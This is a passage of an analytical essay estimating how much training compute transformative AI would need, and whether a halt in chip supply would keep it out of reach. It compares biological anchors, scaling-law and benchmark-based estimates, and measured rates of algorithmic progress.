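The assumed rate of algorithmic progress can matter as much as the choice of anchor. The 3× annual rate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), whose data end in 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated 16× to 60× a year for models released since then. With 3× a year for the first three years and 16× for the next three, the divisor is about 110,000 instead of 729, and the medium-horizon requirement drops to 2.7×10^29,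 just under the world ceiling. But catch-up progress measures how much less compute developers need to repeat what an earlier model did, and it may not carry over to an ability that no model has yet.

If someone did train a model of the size Cotra had in mind, running it would take 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. The 53 million H100e in the extrapolated world stock could then run about four million copies at human speed, assuming 40% utilisation and enough memory. That many copies might be plenty to transform science but would be far too few to take over most of the world's jobs, though better software would raise the number.

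### How the forecast has aged

Cotra combined her requirement with forecasts of spending, chip prices and software to get a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040. She attributed most of the change to further thought and discussion, and little of it to events. She had loosened her definition of transformative AI and found short horizons more plausible than before. Both changes reduce the requirement, and the second shifts weight towards the short-horizon anchor, which a single large site can nearly reach.

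*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reviews the forecast using John Crox's 2025 report card, which compared the inputs of Tom Davidson's 2023 successor model with Epoch AI's measurements. Epoch found that training compute grew 3.6× a year and software efficiency 3.0×, so effective compute grew 10.7× a year. Cotra and Davidson had expected software to improve by only about 30% a year.

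Alexander says Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year. That looks like a slip, because he gives the same figure for the observed growth in training compute alone. For the long run, Cotra assumed that spending would double every two years, chip prices would halve every 2.5 years and software efficiency would double every two to three years. Together, these imply growth of about 2.5× a year.

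GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so effective compute had to grow by a factor of 3×10^11 to reach the requirement of 3×10^34 FLOP. At 2.5× a year, that would take about 29 years, until around 2049, which is very close to Cotra's median. At 10.7× a year, effective compute would reach the same requirement in about 11 years, around 2031.

On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for a little over half of the gap between 2.5× and 10.7×. Much of the rest comes from longer training runs, which the forecast left out, and from spending. The spending comparison is loose because Cotra expected a rapid increase up to 2025 and slower growth only after that. The software error matters most under a halt, since software is the part of the growth that could continue. The 2031 date also assumes that training compute keeps growing 3.6× a year.

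Cotra had warned that she spent less time on software than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test like image classification but cannot yet do so for a transformative task. Alexander points to later research in which the measured rate varied by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one. Cotra's caution was reasonable, but even the unadjusted rate of 1.7× a year, or a factor of 23 over six years, would have been far too slow.

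In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn (2022) kept Cotra's framework but changed her inputs, and estimated that transformative AI would most likely arrive between 2025 and 2040. He expected faster software progress than she did, and thought her model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for uncertain quantities.

### Whether biology constrains AI

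Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, rejected the method altogether. He argued that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the other. He also expected some new approach, too different to count as ordinary software progress, to make the calculation obsolete. Alexander compares this to aeroplanes, which engineers could build in 1920 but not in 1900. Alexander's earlier review, *Bio Anchors* (2022), describes Yudkowsky as expecting that two years before the end of the world, someone will still be publishing a biological estimate that puts human-level AI 30 years away.

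No such break has come so far. Developers got from GPT-3 to the models of 2026 largely by scaling up and refining the same family of methods, as Cotra had assumed. Yudkowsky was nevertheless closer on the date, because he thought AI would arrive before 2050 by one route or another. His objection also matters more under a halt than it did in 2020, because once developers can no longer improve their models by buying more chips, their main option is to look for an approach that needs much less compute.

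Defenders of the anchors usually say they were never meant to be precise. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful because it limits the range of plausible dates. Epoch AI describes the limit as a "soft upper bound". Training one giant model is an unusually brute-force way to build transformative AI, so if it would work by a certain date, a cleverer way would probably work sooner.

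I think this defence works for Cotra's purpose and fails for a halt.

Showing that a halt would keep transformative AI out of reach requires a lower bound, an amount of compute below which nobody could succeed. An upper bound isn't enough, because if 4×10^31 FLOP would suffice, 10^29 might too. The human brain uses only about 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime, although evolution had already shaped it before birth.

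The base year is also in question. Cotra judged how far AI models lag behind brains partly by comparing other technologies with their natural counterparts. In a comment that Alexander relayed in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph argued that most of these comparisons, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020. They would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. If he is right, it is unclear which year's methods the 3×10^34 refers to, and dividing it by six years of progress is less well founded than it looks.

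Alexander finds it hard to tell whether the anchors were right or lucky. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and the one he considers most plausible, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, is close to the average, so dropping all the others would hardly change the forecast. But averaging only helps if the estimates' errors are scattered around the truth, and all six anchors depend on the same assumption that biology is informative.

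Alexander also argues that AI's recent record rules out the short-horizon anchor. Models could already do most tasks that take people seconds, and by February 2026 they were approaching tasks that take a day, yet they were not transformative. This argument confuses two meanings of "horizon". METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the length of experience needed for each piece of training feedback. Developers still do much of their training by having models predict the next token, which has about the shortest horizon possible in Cotra's sense. If models trained largely that way can do a day's work, training with short horizons has carried over to long tasks, which supports the short-horizon anchor. Training on longer tasks with delayed rewards has also contributed, so the evidence is mixed. The choice of anchor matters here because the short and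 medium anchors lie on opposite sides of the world ceiling.

Later models provide little independent support because, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), both Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE model took their compute requirement from Cotra's method. Alexander notes that Davidson's model, once Crox corrects its inputs, gives a date of about 2030, in line with current opinion. That agreement is a weak test of a requirement nobody has yet met. Correcting the growth rates alone moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034. To get to 2030, Crox also cut the requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2×10^32, both assuming 2022 methods.

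He based the lower figure on existing AI models instead of brains. He assumed that the models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and extrapolated to the compute needed to automate all of them. Four years of software progress at 3× a year reduce 2×10^32 FLOP to 2.5×10^30 FLOP, about six times what all the world's chips could do in 100 days.

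## Estimating the requirement from scaling laws and benchmarks

Crox's figure of 2.5×10^30 FLOP is based on what existing AI models can do, so it doesn't depend on whether brains are informative about computer programs. To make this kind of estimate, forecasters choose a score that stands for the capability, such as prediction error or the length of task a model can finish. They measure how the score improves with training compute among models built with the same methods, then extend the trend to the score the capability would need and read off the compute.

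The slope is easier to estimate than the target, because developers often train families of models that differ mainly in size. Choosing a target requires an argument that a particular score would be enough for transformative AI.

### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, used prediction error as the score. (This is Matthew Barnett, not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*.) Their method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, starts from a scaling law that researchers at DeepMind fitted to more than 400 language models in 2022:

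L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting each token of human text. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no amount of training removes, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest, L − E, shrinks as the model and its training data grow.

Now imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or the model wrote it. L − E is the average amount of evidence that each token gives a perfect judge. A judge who starts undecided and stops at 90% confidence needs about 1.76 units of evidence on average. Human judges miss clues and need more text, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply by a "slowdown" factor S. The length of text needed to tell model and human apart is then

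n = S × 1.76 / (L − E)

The main assumption is that if experts cannot tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model must be about as good at science as those scientists.

The required length and the slowdown are both guesses. Epoch AI polled its own staff and got a median slowdown of 53 and an 80% range for the length of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint of about 21,000. These middle values lead to a compute requirement as follows:

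- If a human judge needs 21,000 tokens, a perfect judge needs 21,000 / 53 ≈ 400.
- The loss must therefore fall to within 1.76 / 400 = 0.0044 of its minimum.
- With the best split between model size and data, Epoch AI's constants give L − E ≈ 943 × C^(−0.1535), where C is the training compute in FLOP.
- Solving for C gives about 5×10^34 FLOP with 2022 methods.

Epoch AI treats this result, 5×10^34 FLOP, as a soft upper bound, since there are probably ways to automate science that take less compute than imitating scientists' writing. For its central estimate, it went five-sevenths of the way from 10^25 FLOP to this bound, counted in orders of magnitude, which gives about 10^32 FLOP. Epoch AI's compute-based framework also centres on 10^32 FLOP, assuming 2023 methods, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude.

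The range is enormous because the exponent is small. According to *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, halving L − E doubles the amount of text the judge needs. With an exponent of 0.1535, doubling the text takes about 90 times as much compute, and making it ten times longer takes about 3 million times as much. If a model only had to pass for human over one typical paper of 5,600 tokens, the requirement would drop from 5×10^34 to 9×10^30 FLOP. A slowdown of 290, the 85th percentile in Epoch AI's poll, would instead lower the 5×10^34 figure to 8×10^29, and a slowdown of 10, the 15th percentile, would raise it to 3×10^39.

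Varying both guesses over the polled ranges gives an 80% interval of roughly 10^26 to 10^44 FLOP, or 10^26 to 10^38 after the five-sevenths adjustment. Epoch AI also shifted probability away from the low end, because no training run of 10^25 FLOP had produced transformative AI. Convergence Analysis, a research group that tried the interactive version of the model, found that reasonable changes to the two guesses could delay the median date by decades.

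Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown, in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it. The result could narrow the range by several orders of magnitude, though it would not establish how long the text has to be. No experiment on brains is likely to narrow the range for the biological anchors as much.

The scaling law adds uncertainty. Chinchilla, the model DeepMind trained to test the law, took about 6×10^23 FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates the law by eleven orders of magnitude. Epoch AI gives α and β a standard deviation of 0.05 each. If both were one standard deviation higher and the other constants stayed the same, the requirement would fall from 5×10^34 to 8×10^29 FLOP. Convergence Analysis notes that when Epoch AI tried to replicate DeepMind's fit in 2024, it found inconsistencies in the data. The law also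 describes general internet text, which may be easier to learn than scientific reasoning.

The estimate may not even be an upper bound. A model could pass the test without being able to do science, by writing genuine-looking papers about experiments that nobody ran. The opposite case, where a capable model fails the test, is more familiar. A program can play Go far better than any person in a style that experts recognise at once, and a model might likewise become transformative long before it could pass for a human scientist.

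### Davidson's gap between partial and full automation

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates two compute requirements. Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 methods, AI able to do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional would take 10^36 FLOP, and AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020, would take 10^32 FLOP. Both estimates are for AI that businesses could profitably put to work within a year.

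Davidson based the gap of four orders of magnitude on several pieces of weak evidence. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might separate the two levels, a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and IQ suggest about two. The gap would be more than five if short-horizon training were enough for the first 20% of tasks but the rest needed long-horizon training. It would be smaller if partial automation were so awkward in practice that an AI had to do nearly a whole job before anyone could use it. He considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

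At 3× a year, six years of software progress reduce the two requirements to 1.4×10^29 and 1.4×10^33 FLOP. The ceiling for all the world's chips, 4×10^29 FLOP, lies between them. On Davidson's numbers, a halt today would leave the world with enough chips to train AI that could do a fifth of cognitive work, but far too few for the rest. He valued that fifth at roughly $10 trillion a year, about a tenth of world output, which is less than the half of world wages in Karnofsky's definition.

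The uncertainty of the biological anchors carries over to both figures. Davidson described 10^36 as "pretty large" in his summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, and gave alternative results for 10^31. That lower figure is also the median of the short-horizon anchor, and Colossus 2 could nearly reach it. Crox's correction instead treated 10^36 as a figure for 2022 methods, which would make today's requirement nine times as high.

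### The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, since early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%. The method behind the index, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes, gives each model a capability c and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope a. The expected score is

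σ(a × (c − d))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the fit can compare two models that have no test in common. The original fit used 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

The published index stretches this scale to larger numbers. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous record of 169, held by GPT-6 Astra. Hong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2. In September, Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

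METR's time horizon has a more intuitive unit. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and that the AI usually finishes them several times faster than a person. The human times come from people new to the project, so an eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a newcomer, rather than an experienced employee, eight hours.

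*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, added evidence on skills relevant to AI research. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length, called the time horizon, doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Ajeya Cotra had expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. She conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already looked much too low by March.

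### Converting a target to compute

Two relationships in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* make it possible to translate a time horizon into training compute. The first comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, in which methods stayed the same while compute varied:

c = k × ln F + b

F is training compute, b reflects the quality of the methods, and k averages 0.168. The second relates capability to the time horizon H, in minutes:

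H = e^(3.69c − 4.58)

Together they imply that, if methods stay fixed, the horizon is proportional to training compute raised to the power 3.69 × 0.168 = 0.62. Doubling the horizon therefore takes about 3.1 times as much training compute.

Suppose a model with a 40-hour horizon took 10^27 FLOP, in line with informal estimates for the largest models of 2026. A year of work is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times as long, so a model with a one-year horizon would need 50^(1/0.62) ≈ 550 times as much compute, or 5.5×10^29 FLOP.

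| Target horizon (50% success) | Compute relative to the 40-hour model | Requirement with 2026 methods (FLOP) | Range for k from 0.20 to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (160 hours) | 9× | 9×10^27 | 7×10^27 to 2×10^28 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 550× | 5.5×10^29 | 2×10^29 to 7×10^30 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 210,000× | 2×10^32 | 3×10^31 to 3×10^34 |

The range covers the slopes of the three Llama families. One large site could reach the month-long target. The year-long target is slightly beyond what all the world's chips could reach, and close to the invented requirement of 5×10^29 FLOP. It also corresponds to another improvement as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

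The starting point is a guess because OpenAI has not said how much compute GPT-6 Astra took. If a 40-hour model needed only 10^26 FLOP, the amount most of the 2026 Claude models used, every requirement in the table would be ten times lower. The largest developer could then nearly reach the year-long target by committing all its chips.

Extrapolating the published trend instead of using the slope would understate the compute requirement by a factor of 36, because developers also improve their methods over the period. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon grows tenfold a year and would go from a week to a year in about 20 months. The training compute of frontier models has grown fivefold a year, so it would grow by a factor of 15 in that time. For the year-long target, this would put the requirement at 1.5×10^28 FLOP, which a single site could reach by training for five months.

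*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows how large the contribution from better methods is. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods would have supplied about 0.3 of that with no increase in compute. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to compute growing 4.5× a year, close to the observed rate. A forecast of time horizons after a halt therefore has to model compute and methods separately.

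### How far to trust the scores

Hard tests quickly stop separating the best models. The revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, was one of the last that clearly separated them. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* On the index's S-shaped curve, an improvement that raises a score from 50% to 71% would raise a score of 97.6% to only 99%, a difference so small that a few flawed questions could hide it.

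METR has had the same problem. Before the November update, it warned that its tasks could not reliably support measurements above 16 hours. Cotra gives the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The newer tasks extend the range, but the longest tasks are those where METR most often has to guess how long a person would take.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to see how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would change the compute in the table about fourfold.

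A more serious problem for the conversion is that equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily after that. Models therefore got from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than they could get from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The formula for H is based on models that passed through this easy stretch, so it probably underestimates the compute needed for long horizons, and the year-long target may need more than 5.5×10^29 FLOP.

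Average scores are also a poor measure of reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time on repeated attempts and close variants of the same question. A 50% time horizon requires far less reliability. Without help, a model with a 50% chance of completing each week-long task would finish about one in a thousand projects made up of ten such tasks in a row. Checking and retrying would improve those odds, but only where someone can tell that a task has gone wrong.

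That condition often fails in research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks in METR's update that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. When every model fails a test, there is no trend to extrapolate, so the method can't estimate the compute required for an ability that automated science may well need.

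Nobody knows which benchmark score would correspond to transformative AI. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. A model could have a one-year horizon in software and a one-day horizon in running a laboratory. Setting the target at a career-length horizon instead of a one-month horizon raises the compute requirement by a factor of more than 20,000, and measurements of current models cannot show which target is right.

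Finally, the slope describes models that differ mainly in the size of their main training run, but developers now improve models in other ways too. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 2.28 on the original capability scale, compared with 1.77 for GPT-4o. With methods unchanged, a gain that large would take 21 times as much training compute. Much of the gain came instead from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and from letting the model compute for longer on each question.

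*METR Time Horizons* attributes the speed-up in horizon growth, from about 3× a year before 2024 to 10×, to developers spending more on reinforcement learning. It expects growth to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of training compute. After a halt, developers could still move chips from the main training run to reinforcement learning, or run a finished model for longer. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6×, so developers are getting more agent work from the same amount of compute. A requirement stated only as training compute leaves out these gains and is likely to be too high.

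### Comparison with the biological anchors

The estimates assume the methods of different years. Reducing each by 3× a year makes them comparable with the ceilings for late 2026.

| Estimate | Original figure (FLOP) | With 2026 methods (FLOP) | All chips in the world (4×10^29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, all cognitive tasks | 10^36 (2020) | 1.4×10^33 | Too small by a factor of 3,400 |
| Direct Approach, upper bound | 5×10^34 (2022) | 6×10^32 | Too small by a factor of 1,500 |
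| Medium-horizon biological anchor | 3×10^34 (2020) | 4.1×10^31 | Too small by a factor of 100 |
| Direct Approach, after Epoch AI's adjustment | 10^32 (2023) | 3.7×10^30 | Too small by a factor of 9 |
| One-year time horizon | 5.5×10^29 (2026) | 5.5×10^29 | Too small by a factor of 1.4 |
| Davidson, 20% of cognitive tasks | 10^32 (2020) | 1.4×10^29 | Enough 3 times over |

Most of the estimates based on AI models are lower than the medium-horizon anchor. The exception is the Direct Approach before Epoch AI's adjustment, which is meant as an upper bound. Davidson's figures derive from Cotra's, so they are not separate evidence. AI with a one-year horizon may not be transformative, and using a career-long horizon would raise the one-year estimate to 2×10^32, above the medium-horizon anchor.

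Scaling laws have not made the range much narrower either. Cotra's six medians span 13 orders of magnitude, and the adjusted Direct Approach has an 80% interval of about the same width. The advantage of the newer methods is that researchers can test them against each new model. For now, the answer depends on numbers nobody has measured. If the human slowdown is 290 instead of 53, the Direct Approach's upper bound falls from 6×10^32 to 10^28 FLOP with 2026 methods, and Colossus 2 could perform that much computation in 100 days.

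## Measuring how fast software lowers the requirement when hardware is fixed

The comparisons so far mostly assumed that software progress cuts the compute requirement by a factor of 3 each year. That rate, like every other published estimate, comes from years in which the chip supply was growing. Nobody has measured how quickly developers could find better methods with only the chips they already had, so any estimate of the rate under a halt has to rely on indirect evidence.

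### From 3× to 60× a year

Researchers estimate the rate in two ways. They can pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fit a trend line to those models' compute over time. Or they can fit a statistical model to many AI models at once, relating performance to compute and release date. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho collected estimates from both approaches, including one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and added his own best guess of the rate.

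| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in required compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 3× | 2–40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores of the best models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Anson Ho's best guess | All training | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Benchmark scores of the cheapest models, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–200× |

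The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's estimate also covers post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and to reason. On some benchmarks, early reasoning models improved about as much as they would have with ten times the pre-training compute, so software progress looks fast in any period that includes their arrival. Reasoning models also use far more compute for each answer, which estimates based on training compute don't include.

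The data are also thin. Aaron Scher, who made MIRI's estimate, drew a separate line for each of a dozen capability levels, some through only two or three models. The rates range from 2× to 30,000× a year, with a median of 16× and a weighted geometric mean of 60×. A commenter suspected that a few inefficient models, such as Grok 3, accounted for the result, but when Scher removed them, the median stayed at 16× and the mean fell only to 44×. The same commenter thought the method overstates progress because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, but still predicted that the compute needed for one particular score would fall 13-fold in the following year.

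The statistical model behind the 3× figure assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time, which is false. Ho, who co-wrote that study, calls this criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", because the true rate could be much slower or faster.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that three sources agree on 3× to 4× a year: Epoch AI's older estimate, a guess of 4× by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a 3× estimate from *The Price of Progress* (2025). This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because *The Price of Progress* measured how fast open-weight models became cheaper to run, after subtracting the fall in hardware prices, and training efficiency need not improve at the same rate.

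### Matching an old capability and reaching a new one

The 16× and 60× figures measure catch-up with earlier models, but the question in a halt is how fast developers can reach new capabilities on a fixed stock of chips.

Matching an existing capability is easier than reaching it first, because developers already know it is possible and often have a rough idea of how the leader achieved it. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT for 3% of the training compute. But distillation requires a stronger model to exist already, and the 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT. A sequence of distilled models can therefore show a very fast fall in training compute without bringing any new capability closer.

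*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes closer to what a halt requires. It excludes distilled models and separates the gains from better methods, about 0.3 units of capability a year, from the gains from growing compute. With the average slope of the Llama families, 0.3 units is equivalent to an annual fall in required compute of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6×

The estimate depends heavily on that slope. It is 5× a year using the slope from the original Llama family, 4× using Llama 2 and 20× using Llama 3.1. Across the families, the gain at fixed compute ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. Converted to METR's time horizon, the central estimate implies that the length of task a model can complete would triple each year if training compute were fixed, instead of growing 7.6-fold. The low and high estimates imply 1.4-fold and 6-fold growth a year.

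These figures still overstate how fast software would lower the requirement during a halt, because they hold only the final training run fixed, while the supply of chips for experiments kept growing.

### How much hardware researchers needed

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of MIRI examined how much computing power it took to discover 36 pre-training improvements that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used. For each improvement, he added up the FLOP of the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware.

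Many of the discoveries took little compute. The Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, took about 4×10^19 FLOP on a single machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no compute, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and needed no full training run to check. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model across many chips, took almost no FLOP but needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s to test.

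Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a compute limit. A limit of eight H100s would have allowed about half of them, and so would a limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. These shares are probably underestimates, since researchers with fewer chips could have run them for longer or planned their experiments more carefully.

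A halt at the end of 2026 would be much looser than either limit. Barnett found that the hardware used to develop new methods had grown 2.1× a year and the FLOP 2.5× a year. If those trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. Colossus 2 alone could support nearly 1,500 such projects at once. At 2.1× a year, the median project would need the whole site about ten years later.

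Barnett names several limits of the study:

- Published papers leave out failed experiments, so the true amount of computing was higher, though researchers might have managed with less.
- The first paper on a method often doesn't test it at large scale, and later papers that do so can be much more expensive.
- He did not count the earlier research that each innovation built on.
- Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep many of their methods secret, and these may have needed more compute.
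- He covered only pre-training, while much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning.
- Some papers do not report their hardware, and developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 innovations he catalogued for DeepSeek-V3.

The result is also hard to use for predicting progress because the study gives each innovation equal weight, so a small change to a training schedule counts as much as the Transformer. Half of the innovations could account for nearly all of the gains or very little of them.

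### Methods that pay off only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the gains from individual innovations to try to reproduce Ho and colleagues' estimate that pre-training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

The researchers first swapped out a small Transformer's modern components one at a time, such as the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters) and the way the model tracks word order. Most of these components saved less than a factor of two in compute. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the switch to the Transformer, predicted a 22-fold improvement over an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

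Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The avoidable part of the prediction error fell as a power of compute, C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for Transformers. Because of this difference in exponents, the Transformer's advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. It was 7.9-fold at the higher of the two error levels they compared and 29-fold at the lower one. A Transformer without the improvements made since 2017 had nearly the same exponent as a modern one, so those improvements save about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

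Extrapolated to a typical large training run of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, the gains are:

- 352× from replacing LSTMs with Transformers.
- 3.7× from the "Chinchilla" rule, which trains smaller models on more data and matters more in larger runs.
- 2.6× from everything else they included.

Together, these innovations reduce the compute requirement by a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1× a year since 2012. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of that reduction on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the same innovations might reduce the requirement by a factor of only 20.

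The extrapolation is the weak point, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude short of the runs they are supposed to explain. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter can bring the total down to 485× or up to about 36,000×. Ho also objects that the study takes its figures for better training data from other papers, although he thinks data may be the main source of progress. Developers now filter their data heavily and generate much of it with other models.

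The role of scale could also be larger than the study found. Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, with a constant 2× saving in compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that put the saving at 7× and 20× and found that it grows with compute.

### Cheap to discover, valuable at scale

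The two studies appear to support opposite predictions. Barnett concluded that compute limits alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, while Gundlach and colleagues thought that limits on scaling might slow it substantially.

Their measurements are compatible, though, because Barnett measured how much compute it took to discover the Transformer, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much it helped. The discovery took very little compute, but the Transformer became very valuable only when developers trained larger models.

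Past rates of efficiency improvement can overstate how fast the compute requirement falls if they are measured against an old architecture. If researchers had discovered nothing after the Transformer and had only trained bigger models every year, their efficiency relative to LSTMs would have kept rising. But the compute needed for a future capability would not have fallen, because any estimate based on current methods already assumes a Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which the same series of models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not improve relative to ordinary Transformers.

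To measure software progress during a halt, we should compare new methods with those in use on the day it starts. Leaving the Transformer out of Gundlach and colleagues' total gives a rough rate for new discoveries. The remaining gains multiply to 2.6 × 3.7 ≈ 10×, or about 1.5× a year if they all arrived between 2017 and 2023. Including the figures they take from other papers for better data (up to 3×) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.7×) raises this to about 1.9× a year.

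That is probably too low for 2026, because it leaves out post-training. It is also hard to reconcile with the 6× from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which compares recent models with the Llama families. Nearly all of these are Transformers, so the switch from LSTMs cannot explain the 6×. Newer methods that work better at scale could explain some of it, but the paper reports having too little data to test whether progress depends on scale. Given both estimates, a rate between 2× and 10× on the first day of a halt seems defensible, and 3× is a cautious choice within that range.

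After a halt in chip supply, training runs could keep growing for a year or more, and new methods that need scale would keep yielding gains until the runs reached the largest size that existing chips could support.

What happens after that is harder to predict. Forethought describes each level of compute as making a new pool of improvements available. Researchers gradually exhaust the pool, and a halt would keep them from reaching the next one. But the pool at today's scale is new and may be larger than earlier ones, in which case progress at fixed compute could be faster than in the past. Forethought also concludes that if most gains depend on scale, a firm limit on the size of training runs works better than people thought, and governments have less reason to restrict research.

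Better experiments could settle much of this. Researchers could work out how much compute each of Barnett's 36 innovations saves at today's scale, to see whether the half that took little compute to develop matters. Repeating the LSTM comparison with runs a thousand times larger would test the extrapolation. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, propose giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They add that some tests would need as much compute as a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

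### Developers with fewer chips

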